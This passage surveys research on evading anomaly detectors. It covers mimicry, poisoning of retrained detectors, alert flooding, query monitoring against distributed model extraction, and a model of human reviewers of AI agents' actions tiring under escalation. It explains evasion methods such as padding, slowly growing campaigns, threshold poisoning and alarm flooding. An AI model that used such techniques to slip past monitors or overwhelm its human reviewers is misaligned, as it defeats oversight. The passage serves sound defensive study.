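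Mimicry also works on network traffic. In 2006, Fogla and colleagues described polymorphic blending, an attack on detectors that compare a packet's byte frequencies with those of normal traffic. The attacker re-encodes the hostile code using common byte values, then pads it until the frequencies match. Suppose normal packets are 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and the hostile code consists of six x's and four y's. Writing a for x and b for y gives six a's and four b's. Adding four a's, two b's and four c's produces a 20-character packet with the normal proportions. The packet must also contain a decoder that restores the code, and the decoder's bytes have to fit the profile too.

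### Provenance graphs

Much recent work on intrusion detection uses provenance graphs. Their nodes are processes, files and network connections, and their edges are interactions, such as a process reading a file. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues added ordinary-looking activity to attacks recorded in such graphs. This let the attacks evade every graph detector the team tested without changing what the attacks did, according to *SoK* (2026), Heinzl and Nissl's survey of intrusion detection on individual computers.

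An intruder can hide unusual activity by diluting it with ordinary activity. Suppose a detector flags any group of connected nodes in which more than 20% of the edges are unusual. An attack with 10 unusual edges out of 20 scores 50%. If the intruder adds 180 ordinary edges, the score falls to 5%, below the threshold. A detector that judges every edge separately would still find the 10 unusual ones.

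Several research groups have therefore argued that detectors with local features resist mimicry. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, score each node on its attributes, its pattern of connections and the plausibility of its interactions. Seven different rules combine these scores, and the detector flags a node if at least four of the rules do. The attack that Goyal's group had released caused no misses when Yang and colleagues ran it, but it slightly increased false alarms, probably because the added edges looked odd where the attack had put them. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark, published with a detector called Velox, in which the same attack had little effect on detectors that score single nodes or edges.

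In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) present a detector that learns a separate profile of normal behaviour for each process name, file name and network port. It flags a node that strays too far from its own profile or fits another one better, for example a web server that behaves like a file-search tool. Filler that is normal for some other program therefore makes the attack more conspicuous. They tried Goyal's attack on one data set, and detection stayed stable. However, even without mimicry their detector had found only 19 malicious nodes there and missed 53, so the attack had few detections to prevent.

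In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added edges directly between malicious and benign nodes and found that local scoring isn't always enough. The table gives the AUROC of their detector, MirGuard, and three earlier ones by the share of the graph that the attack changed.

| Detector | No attack | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.756 |
| MAGIC | 0.997 | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.745 |
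| FLASH | 0.978 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.828 |
| MirGuard | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.972 |

All three earlier detectors score individual nodes, and the Velox benchmark had included them among those that Goyal's attack hardly affected. The results probably differ because Goyal's group tried to make a whole section of the graph look normal, while Sang and colleagues changed the immediate surroundings of each malicious node. These detectors describe a node partly by combining information from its neighbours, so an intruder can dilute that description too.

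The exact figures need some caution because, for ThreaTrace and MAGIC at the 50% level, Sang and colleagues report precision too low to be consistent with the F1 score beside it, which combines precision with the detection rate. They also acknowledge that changes on that scale would be hard to make without leaving traces.

These results don't show how the new detectors would perform against an adaptive attacker. Yang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both reused an attack built for a different kind of detector, and Yang and colleagues name adaptive evasion as the next challenge. The attacks in the table change a preset share of the graph and don't account for MirGuard's score. MirGuard also trains on graphs with randomly added and removed edges, which resemble the ones in the test.

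*Cutting the Fuse* (2025) comes closer to an adaptive test because it describes inserting benign-looking structures into attack graphs and keeping only the results that evade the detector. It proposes identifying the structures responsible for each miss and feeding them back to the detector, but an attacker could then repeat the search on the repaired version.

An intruder who knew about identity profiles could choose both which program to control and filler that is normal for that program. In Wagner and Soto's terms, Yan and colleagues give each program its own, smaller set A, but the intruder needs only one program whose set overlaps with M. Administrative tools are good candidates because their normal work includes much of what an intruder wants to do. Heinzl and Nissl note that attackers already abuse tools such as PowerShell, and that the resulting graphs closely resemble those of ordinary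 administration.

Attackers can also blend in without knowing anything about the detector. Yang and colleagues' detector missed one of 17 attack campaigns that professional testers had carried out years before it existed. One node in the missed campaign had a stranger pattern of connections than 99% of normal nodes, but it ranked at only about the 40th percentile on each of the detector's other two scores.

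### Many accounts that each look normal

An attacker can also divide the work among many accounts so that no account does anything unusual. Companies that sell access to AI models face this in distillation, where someone collects a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asks what a provider can learn from the queries alone when the attacker has removed any payment or network data that would link the accounts.

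The monitor looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way, and compares them with the most distinctive groups of earlier weeks. Khilar tested it on logs of real chatbot conversations, replacing 50 of the users with accounts that each sent as many queries as a typical user, but drew them from a mathematics training set. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, three versions of the monitor caught the campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost nothing.

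Groups of ordinary users also behave alike, for instance when hundreds of students face the same homework deadline. Suppose that a harmless group whose queries follow exactly the same probability distribution as the attackers' appears in a fraction π of weeks, independently of what everyone else does. Let β be the monitor's power, the probability that it raises an alarm when the attackers are present. It must raise an alarm with the same probability when the harmless group is present, because the data look the same. Those weeks alone produce false alarms at a rate of πβ. If the provider tolerates a false-alarm rate of at most α, then πβ ≤ α, and so

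β ≤ α/π.

If α is 1% and a harmless double appears in 20% of weeks, no monitor can catch the attackers more than 5% of the time. If the double appears in 2% of weeks, the limit is 50%, and at 1% or below the bound no longer restricts the monitor. Wagner and Soto's condition concerns one detector, and a better one might have a smaller set A. Khilar's bound holds for every test that uses the same data, so the provider can exceed this bound only by finding a new kind of evidence on which the two groups differ.

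Such groups do occur. Khilar simulated a harmless team that used 3 or 10 accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics problems. One version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

### What imperfect mimicry buys

Attackers who resemble ordinary users closely, but not exactly, leave a small amount of evidence every week, and a patient monitor can add it up. If weekly scores are independent, the best test needs on average about

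ln(1/α) / D

weeks to detect a continuing campaign. Here D is the relative entropy between the scores in weeks with and without the campaign, which measures how different the two distributions are. Suppose the monitor only notes whether each week's score is high, which happens in 10% of normal weeks. If the campaign raises this to 50%, D is 0.51, and with α = 1% detection takes about 9 weeks. If the campaign raises it only to 20%, D is 0.044 and detection takes about 104 weeks.

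Better mimicry thus delays detection but does not prevent it if the campaign continues. However, an alarm in the second year comes too late if the attacker got everything they needed in the first.

However, the attacker can make only slow progress in that time. The hardest campaign to detect consists of real users' queries with a slightly larger share of useful ones. In the chatbot logs, 1.48% of queries were useful for learning mathematics. At that rate, 12 weeks of 1,640 queries each would include about 291 useful ones. Khilar calculates that the attacker could add only about 51 more before a monitor that knew which accounts to watch would notice. The number of extra useful queries grows with the square root of the total number of queries, so quadrupling the total would only double it.

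A simpler trick is to pad every account with ordinary queries. On the later weeks, the first version of the monitor caught no campaigns in which half the queries were padding. Another version caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up, because it compares the direction of each account's deviation from normal and ignores its size. If an account deviates by (6, 8) on two measures, adding an equal number of average queries reduces the deviation to (3, 4), which is half as long but points the same way.

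To measure what an attacker loses by evading detection, Khilar trained a small language model on the answers each campaign would have collected and tested it on school mathematics problems. The table shows the gain from 3,000 queries and how often the padding-resistant version of the monitor caught each campaign.

| Campaign | Gain (percentage points) | Weeks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a mathematics training set | 10.4 | 100% |
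| The same, with half the queries as padding | 7.6 | 50–96% |
| Problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | Evaded every version |
| Real users' queries, weighted towards mathematics | 2.2 | At most 4% |

No campaign that evaded all versions of the monitor kept more than 42% of the detectable campaign's benefit. The attacker ran short of queries that were both useful and typical of real users. For example, only 7.9% of the rewritten problems passed as something a user might have written.

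The 42% comes from one small model, one set of problems and two training runs, and the hidden campaigns produced between 4 and 18 extra correct answers out of 400. A larger model could already do the mathematics and only had to learn the answer format. It gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and no more from 900. Padded queries worked just as well, so hiding did not reduce the attacker's gain.

The test conditions also favoured the monitor. The 50 hostile accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts it watched, whereas a large provider might have 50 among 100,000. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version of the monitor that combined a low false-alarm rate with useful detection. A campaign that started small and grew slowly also defeated the monitor, because it distorted the record of normal weeks.

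Some attackers have plenty of realistic queries because they resell access to the model and forward their customers' requests. Khilar cites a report by the AI company Anthropic on a relay that sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. If relayed traffic has the same distribution as ordinary users' traffic, the bound α/π applies with π close to 1, and the monitor can do no better than raise alarms at random. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and one that forwarded only the most valuable requests might still be detectable.

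## Gradual poisoning of detectors that keep learning

If a detector keeps learning, an attacker who can't mimic normal behaviour may still be able to change what the detector classifies as normal.

Designers let detectors keep learning because normal behaviour changes. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites two data sets recorded at different times on the same industrial test plant. The signals had drifted so far that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer. Khilar had a similar problem with chatbot logs. Thresholds set once, on early weeks, raised alarms in 12% of later weeks without an attack. The target was 1%.

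New data usually arrive too fast to check by hand, so detectors are commonly retrained on everything they didn't flag. This keeps out blatant attacks, but an input just inside the boundary is accepted and moves the boundary outwards, so the next input can be slightly further out.

### Dragging a running mean

Kloft and Laskov calculate how fast an attacker can poison a very simple detector. It computes the mean c of its training points and flags any new point more than a distance r from c. The attacker wants it to accept a particular point A that is farther away than r. The best poison point is at distance r from c in the direction of A, because no other accepted point moves the mean further in that direction.

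Let D be the distance the mean has moved towards A, measured in radii. If A starts three radii from the mean, the detector accepts A once D reaches 2.

Suppose first that the detector remembers every point, starting with n honest ones, and that all new points come from the attacker. The k-th poison point lies one radius beyond the current mean and has a weight of about 1/(n + k), so it moves the mean by 1/(n + k) radii. After i poison points,

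D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. Solving for i shows the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 1,000, moving the mean by two radii takes about 6,400 points and moving it by five takes about 147,000. Nelson and Joseph found in 2006 that the number of points needed grows exponentially with distance, which makes the detector look safe.

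However, a detector that remembers everything also adapts more and more slowly to honest changes. Designers therefore often keep a window of fixed size n and drop an old point whenever a new one arrives. If the dropped point lies at the current mean, each poison point moves the mean by exactly 1/n radii, and

D = i/n.

Moving the mean by two radii now takes 2,000 poison points, and moving it by five takes 5,000. Dropping a random point gives the same displacement on average. Dropping the oldest point can move the mean further, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent. The oldest points lie behind the moving mean, so removing them pushes it forward. If the honest points average out at the original mean, about 1,160 poison points are enough to move the mean by two radii with this rule.

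An attacker can still shift the detector when it drops the new point's nearest neighbour, even though poison points should then tend to replace one another. In simulations with a window of 100 points, the mean moved in proportion to the number of poison points, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. Kloft and Laskov also tried this rule on real web requests, with 250 training points and 20 exploits. Every attack succeeded, and none needed more replacements than 35% of the window size.

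### When honest data pull back

An attacker rarely supplies all the data. Suppose each new point is poison with probability v and honest otherwise, and the honest points are centred on the original mean. A poison point moves the mean forward by 1/n radii. An honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, which is more the further the mean has moved. The expected change in D per new point is therefore

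(v − (1 − v)·D) / n.

This reaches zero at D = v/(1 − v). The expected displacement rises towards that value but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts.

| Detector with n = 1,000 | Poison points for 2 radii | Poison points for 5 radii |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory, all new data hostile | About 6,400 | About 147,000 |
| Fixed window, all new data hostile | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Fixed window, 10% of new data hostile | Out of reach (limit 0.11 radii) | Out of reach (limit 0.11 radii) |

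To move the mean by two radii, the attacker would have to supply at least two thirds of the data. This limit applies to the average displacement. A particular attack could move the mean further by chance, but the variation becomes small when the window is large.

The proof assumes that honest points are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and that all of them lie within one radius of the original mean. It also assumes that the detector keeps accepting them however far its mean moves, which Kloft and Laskov call artificial. Once the ball has shifted, the detector rejects the honest points that fall outside it. Those points no longer pull the mean back, so the attack speeds up.

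Their main theorem drops that assumption and adds a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the system restores a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. For honest data spread symmetrically around the original mean, the expected displacement then stays below

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With v = 10% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii instead of 0.111, so the more realistic model is only slightly worse for the defender.

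The protection from a limit of 0.11 radii depends on how far attacks lie from normal data. The 20 web exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the boundary, so an attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. A 10% share would have been enough for five of the 20. In the one case that Kloft and Laskov simulated in detail, the formula predicted that the attacker needed 15.2% of the traffic, and the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

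They argue that such a share would be very expensive on a busy website. That argument doesn't apply to a plant's water-level sensor or a robot's only camera, because whoever controls the device supplies all of its readings. In that case v = 1 and there is no limit.

### Boiling frogs

Security researchers call this kind of slow attack a boiling frog, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly heating. In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues studied it on a detector that monitors traffic across a whole backbone network. The detector finds the principal components, or main directions of variation, of the traffic on all the links. It raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic lies outside them.

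An attacker who plans to flood one route first adds irregular bursts of junk traffic, called chaff, to that route. The extra variance pulls one of the detector's main directions towards the route, so the later flood resembles ordinary variation. In the boiling-frog version, the detector retrains every week and the attacker adds slightly more chaff each time. This takes longer but needs much less chaff. Moderate amounts of chaff substantially raised the chance of evading the detector.

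Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values can't inflate. Suppose ten readings each lie 1 unit from the median, and chaff pushes one out to 10 units. The mean squared deviation rises from 1 to 10.9, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold in a way that resists outliers. Poisoning had little effect on what this detector learned, and under attack it kept a much better balance between misses and false alarms than the original detector.

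The median stops being robust once the attacker controls about half of the readings. Below that point, a minority of unusual readings has little effect on it, even when those readings are legitimate. A detector built on the median will therefore be slow to accept a new kind of legitimate traffic that makes up a tenth of the total.

### Industrial plants

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reported a much more reassuring result for autoencoders that monitor industrial plants. They tried to poison one so that it would miss ten recorded attacks on a small water-treatment plant. In each attack, someone falsified a sensor reading, for example by reporting a low water level so that the plant would overfill a tank. The poisoning failed in all ten cases, and they suggested that detectors of this type are more robust than those for images or malware.

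Two years later, Kravchik and colleagues, now with two more co-authors, found the opposite when they tested seven of the same ten attacks. In their simpler method, the attacker starts with normal readings and moves them halfway towards the planned attack. If the detector raises an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise the detector retrains on the false readings, and the attacker continues from there.

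When the autoencoder processed two consecutive readings at a time, the poisoning hid all seven attacks after 1 to 11 poisoned samples, each a stretch of false readings. When it processed 30 at a time, the poisoning still hid six of the seven, after 5 to 39 samples.

The reversal is probably largely due to a change in the test. The public recordings contain the false readings but not the true water levels behind them, so in 2020 the attacker had to start from a rough reconstruction of those levels. For the later study, the researchers decided that such reconstructions would distort the results, so they applied the same falsifications to normal recordings. The 2020 result therefore looks more like the failure of a particular attack than evidence of a robust detector. However, the later test was somewhat easy for the attacker, because the detector modelled only three or four of the plant's 51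 signals for each attack and the attacker knew everything about the detector.

Kravchik and colleagues then tested attacks on a simulated chemical plant whose controllers react to false readings, often in ways that set off the detector or shut the plant down too early. The attacker needed two extra models, one to predict the plant's reaction and one to predict shutdowns, both trained on many simulated runs. With these, all four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Three caused no alarms, and the fourth caused alarms only just before the plant shut down, too late to be of use.

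Keeping the detector secret helped more here than it did with image detectors. Poison computed for an autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 settings tested. It still lowered the convolutional network's error about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to hide the attack.

### Poisoning the threshold

A detector's threshold can be easier to poison than its mean. Khilar's monitor for coordinated accounts, described in the previous section, sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from past weeks. On the data used to design it, the monitor caught 95% of campaigns that arrived at full size. It caught only 12% of campaigns that grew steadily over the eight weeks from which it learned what was normal.

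The table shows the same attack on the later weeks, which had played no part in the design.

| Version of the monitor | Caught if abrupt | Caught after a slow start |
|---|---|---|
| First version, threshold from the last eight weeks | 79% | 32% |
| First version, threshold from all earlier weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Padding-resistant version | 98% | 32% |
| Version that scores several groups of accounts | 89% | 0% |

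For the running mean, a long memory was the best protection, but here the version with the longer memory did worse. Each poison point has a weight of only 1/n in a mean. The 99th percentile depends entirely on the highest 1% of scores, so an attacker can set the threshold by contributing slightly more than 1% of the record, with high scores. The later test began with 31 weeks of history, so a single contaminated week made up more than 3% of the record. To control a median, an attacker would need to contribute about half the record. But a monitor meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks has to estimate the extreme scores of normal weeks, and a few contaminated weeks can produce similar scores.

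### Drift too slow for a fixed baseline

A detector that never updates what it counts as normal can't be poisoned this way, but it can still miss slow changes. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested this on four simulated walking and running robots. Each had a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the robot's action. The detectors compared the prediction error with its level during the first 300 steps of a run, when the observations were correct. After that, an error in the velocity readings grew by a fixed amount at every step.

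The detectors went from almost never detecting the drift to almost always detecting it within a narrow range of drift rates. This threshold was between 0.0001 and 0.012 units per step, depending on the robot and the detector's settings. Larger and more accurate world models didn't lower the threshold. One robot, a one-legged hopper, often fell before any detector reacted. At a drift of 0.05 units per step, it fell after 25 steps on average without an alarm, but it also fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift.

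Hong concludes that the world model treats slow drift as normal variation, but the length of the runs may explain part of the result. Each run lasted at most 700 steps after the drift began, so a drift of 0.0001 per step never exceeded 0.07 in total. A longer run might have exposed it.

The same caution applies to the finding that no detector flagged an error that swung back and forth. The largest swing was 0.5, whereas a steady drift of 0.001 per step reaches 0.7 by the end of a run. The detectors may have missed the swings because they were small, not because they were periodic.

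When inputs drift slowly, a detector that keeps retraining compares each new input with data that have already drifted, so the total drift never shows. Against a fixed baseline, the drift would add up and might eventually become visible.

### Following honest change without following an attacker

If a detector can follow honest change at a certain speed, an attacker can shift it at the same speed. For example, if normal behaviour sometimes moves by 0.05 radii a week, the detector has to keep up, and an attacker who imitates that change can move it by two radii in 40 weeks. Limiting the speed of adaptation delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. No rule based only on the data can tell honest change from an attack when both produce the same data, as with Khilar's harmless groups that behave exactly like attackers.

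Kloft and Laskov's safeguard can stop a detector from learning when it most needs updating. If a software update changes what honest requests look like, the detector flags them, the false-alarm rate jumps and learning stops. A person then has to decide whether the new requests are honest. The safeguard also requires a way to tell which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov measured the false-alarm rate on 500 requests known to be honest, but a fixed set goes out of date as normal behaviour changes.

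Keeping a frozen copy of the old reference data is another option. In Khilar's tests, this raised the detection rate for campaigns that started slowly from 12% to 44%, less than half the rate for abrupt campaigns. False alarms rose to 5.2%, about five times the target, because honest traffic had also changed since the copy was made. Khilar also built a test that raised an alarm when the scores against the frozen and updated references diverged, but it caught only 3% of the slow campaigns.

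To detect slow drift, Hong applied CUSUM, a standard statistical test that adds up small deviations over time, to the robots' prediction errors. The test gave false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift, because the errors wandered even when the observations were correct.

Some defences slow poisoning with only modest drawbacks. Kravchik and colleagues found that lowering the alarm threshold forced the attacker to use more poison and made some attacks fail. On the water plant, they could lower the threshold to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. Giving the autoencoder more consecutive readings at a time also helped, and reduced its overall detection score by only 2% to 4%.

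Kravchik and colleagues also ran two autoencoders together, one with 2 readings as input and the other with 22, and counted an alarm from either as a detection. On artificial signals, hiding a fairly large attack took 8 poisoned samples against the first alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against both. An attacker with unlimited time could still train a single detector to accept almost any attack on these signals. They consider such long attacks impractical, since normal drift would gradually undo the poisoning and an operator might notice.

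The designer can also use information that doesn't come from the incoming data. Before a retrained detector goes into use, an automatic check can confirm that it still flags a fixed set of dangerous inputs, such as recordings in which a tank reads empty after its inlet has been open for an hour. Legitimate changes in the plant rarely make such a reading safe, so the set goes out of date more slowly than a record of normal behaviour. Like a proof against mimicry, the check covers only what the designer listed, so an attacker who knows the list can use poisoning to make the detector accept other dangerous inputs.

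## False-alarm flooding and alert fatigue

A gate that calls a human depends on that person taking its alarms seriously, which is hard when almost all of them are false. Suppose a detector checks a million inputs a day, ten of which are attacks, and flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless inputs. It raises about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real.

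Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to intrusion detectors in 2000. The fallacy is to ignore how rare an event is (its base rate) when judging what an alarm means. If a share π of inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share d of the attacks and a share f of the harmless inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

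When attacks are rare, at least half the alarms are real only if the false-alarm rate f is at most about πd, where π is the fraction of inputs that are attacks and d is the fraction of attacks detected. In the example, that limit is about one in 100,000.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms, if the detector catches 99% of attacks | Real alarms, if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
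| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 33% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth can raise the share of alarms that are real almost tenfold, while doubling the detection rate at most doubles it. Many of the image experiments in earlier sections used a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. At a million inputs a day, that threshold would cause 50,000 false alarms daily, and only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real.

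Axelsson's example is a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and a single security officer who has other duties. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate had to be about one in 100,000 and compared this with published results. Two anomaly detectors had at least ten times that rate, while the best signature-based detectors, which look for descriptions of known attacks, came close to it. The results for anomaly detectors came from a single 1993 study.

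### Fatigue and flooding

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention or trust in people who handle too many alarms. Ordinary behaviour causes enough false alarms to produce it without an attacker, but an attacker can exploit it. Axelsson mentions the advice, already old at the time, to break into a building during normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms and are more likely to dismiss a real one.

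A low false-alarm rate doesn't prevent flooding, because the attacker triggers the alarms deliberately and chooses their number and timing. In the last row of the table, half of about 20 daily alarms are real. An attacker who adds 1,000 harmless inputs that trigger the detector reduces that share to about 1%, even though those inputs make up only 0.1% of the traffic. The detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs stays the same, so a benchmark would not reveal the problem.

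### Stick and squealing

In March 2001, a program called Stick drew wide attention to the flooding of intrusion detectors with false alarms. Klemencic (2001) forwarded the announcement by Stick's author to a security mailing list in *Re: Statefull inspection on IDS - Stick*. Stick used the published rules of Snort, a free signature-based detector, and built a packet to trigger each one. It sent these packets in random order from false addresses, causing about 250 alarms a second. Snort used all of its computer's processing power and began to drop packets. RealSecure, a commercial detector, failed two seconds after the attack began.

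A flood of false alarms can also overwhelm the people who read them. Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, treat the path from detector to operator as a communication channel with a fixed capacity that an attacker can fill. Once staff can no longer tell real alarms from false ones, the attacker can hide a genuine attack in the flood.

Patton, Yurcik and Doss, in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called the deliberate triggering of false alarms "squealing". Their unreleased tool imitated almost all of Snort's rules and could trigger several hundred kinds of alarm. They expected competent administrators to recognise a flood of alarms like Stick's, but squealing can be much less conspicuous. An attacker can forge the source of an alarm to frame an innocent party, or plant enough false alarms to discredit the detector's log as evidence.

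In conditioning, an attacker keeps triggering one harmless alarm until staff classify it as a known false positive, then carries out a real attack that triggers the same alarm. The experiments on Snort showed that an attacker can cause the alarms, but they didn't involve security staff, so the effects on people were predictions.

An attack can also hide behind a less serious alarm. An earlier version of Snort stopped checking a packet after the first matching rule. In *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer modified a real exploit so that it also matched a rule for minor activity, and Snort reported only the minor activity. Administrators with little time often look only at the most serious alerts, so they might not have investigated the attack. A later version reported the most specific matching rule instead, which made this trick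 harder but still possible in principle.

### From signatures to novelty scores

All these attacks targeted signature rules, from which an attacker can learn exactly what will raise an alarm. Mutz and colleagues therefore consider signature-based detectors more vulnerable to flooding than anomaly detectors. Patton and colleagues thought anomaly detectors were probably vulnerable too, but didn't test any.

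A novelty detector has no list of rules for an attacker to copy, but any sufficiently strange input will trigger an alarm. Several of the image detectors in earlier sections separated random noise perfectly from photographs, so an attacker could trigger them at will by sending noise. The detector would be right that the noise is novel, but every alarm would still take up an operator's time. Making a detector better at recognising strange inputs can therefore make it easier to flood.

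Rejecting impossible inputs stops the simplest floods. Snort's developers responded to Stick by tracking network connections, so that Snort could ignore packets that didn't belong to one. Without this check, Mutz and colleagues' tool reliably triggered 949 of Snort's 1,243 rules. With it, the fake traffic no longer triggered the 739 of those rules that concern TCP, a protocol that requires a connection, but it still triggered the other 210. A novelty gate could similarly reject corrupt files and impossible sensor values before scoring them, but inputs that are valid but strange would still trigger the detector.

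A detector that raises few alarms during a flood of fake attacks may just be bad at detecting attacks. Net Prowler, a commercial product, raised alarms for only about 11% of the fake attacks that triggered Snort. Mutz and colleagues then tried seven real attacks, and Net Prowler missed five of them while Snort missed none. Net Prowler probably seemed resistant to flooding mostly because it had fewer or different rules.

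Conditioning staff to dismiss false alarms can also poison a novelty detector that keeps learning. If the detector retrains on inputs that staff have marked as harmless, the real attack might raise no alarm.

### How analysts cope with false alarms

In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff could tolerate. Judging from research on power stations and other industrial plants, Axelsson expected most operators to lose all faith in a detector if half its alarms were false.

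*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a direct test with 52 volunteers from a university's computing mailing lists, security office and security courses. They played junior analysts deciding which alarms to pass on to a senior colleague. Each alarm reported two logins to the same account from cities too far apart to travel between in that time. In one group, 25 of the 50 alarms were false (50%), and in the other, 43 of 50 were (86%). The results exclude one participant who failed an attention check.

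| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The low score in the second row mostly reflects the base rate rather than worse judgement. An analyst who passes on 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones would score 80% in the first group but only 39% in the second, where far fewer alarms are real. The effect on review time is clearer. Participants took about 16 seconds per alarm in the first group and 21 in the second. At that speed, a person would need more than an hour to review one second of Stick's output.

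The experiment found no significant fall in the share of real alarms passed on. The second group passed on 69% on average, compared with 78% in the first, but it saw only seven real alarms, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate fall. The sessions also lasted less than an hour, and nobody tried to flood the participants. The paper cites an earlier study of phishing emails, in which Sawyer and Hancock found a loss of accuracy only when 99% of the messages were harmless. People may cope well when 86% of alarms are false but badly when 99.9% are.

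Security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers, work with such proportions every day. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois with a nine-person security team. The centre's network monitor averaged about 134,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2020, and about 24,000 a day after the team introduced automatic blocking. Of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period, 1,114, or about 0.01%, came from successful attacks.

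Only three attacks produced these 1,114 alerts. A break-in through a badly configured database caused 1,101 of them, while a case of unauthorised cryptocurrency mining caused one, on a day with 24,921 alerts. The share of alerts that are real is therefore a poor guide to how hard an attack is to find. The database attack raised its first alert at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognised it at 7:11. The number of other alerts may have contributed to this delay, but so may the smaller night shift.

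Outsiders sometimes flooded the team with alerts without meaning to. In 2018, a botnet scanning the internet for vulnerable machines caused an abnormal number of alerts, and scans for a newly discovered software flaw contributed to another peak in 2022. The monitor also raised no relevant alert for four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in these centres, who did not regard false positives as a major issue. To investigate this surprising result, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. By contrast, 14 of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed.

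The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a false positive. One analyst in the interviews said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives. But many alarms described as false positives are benign triggers, where the detector correctly found what it was looking for but the activity was legitimate. For example, a shop that sold a "drop table" set off an alarm with every sale, because the same words form a command for deleting data. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false positives can consider false positives a minor problem and still have far too many alarms.

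Novelty detectors are especially prone to benign triggers, because legitimate behaviour often changes. One interviewee's team investigated a surge of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about. At the Illinois centre, 49% of alerts in the later period were benign triggers and another 27% were failed attacks.

When there are too many alarms, people may ignore real ones or pass on too many. In 2013, a malware detector at the retailer Target flagged the program that was stealing customers' card details. One security team passed the alarm on, but a second ignored it. Staff had also disabled the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most centres avoid automatic responses because they don't trust their tools. However, an engineer at one of the centres said analysts there passed on many alarms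 to customers because they feared missing an attack. The volunteers in the experiment also tended to pass on too much. The interviews came mainly from British and European security firms whose managers arranged access, so the balance between the two responses may differ elsewhere.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or rejects the actions of AI agents. A guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to the reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

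r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. Turan assumed this decline and didn't measure it in people.

The guard uses fixed rules and a language model to score 125 actions, such as deleting files or changing software, that Turan labelled by hand. The table shows how the results change as the guard escalates more of these actions.

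| Reviews before fatigue sets in (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

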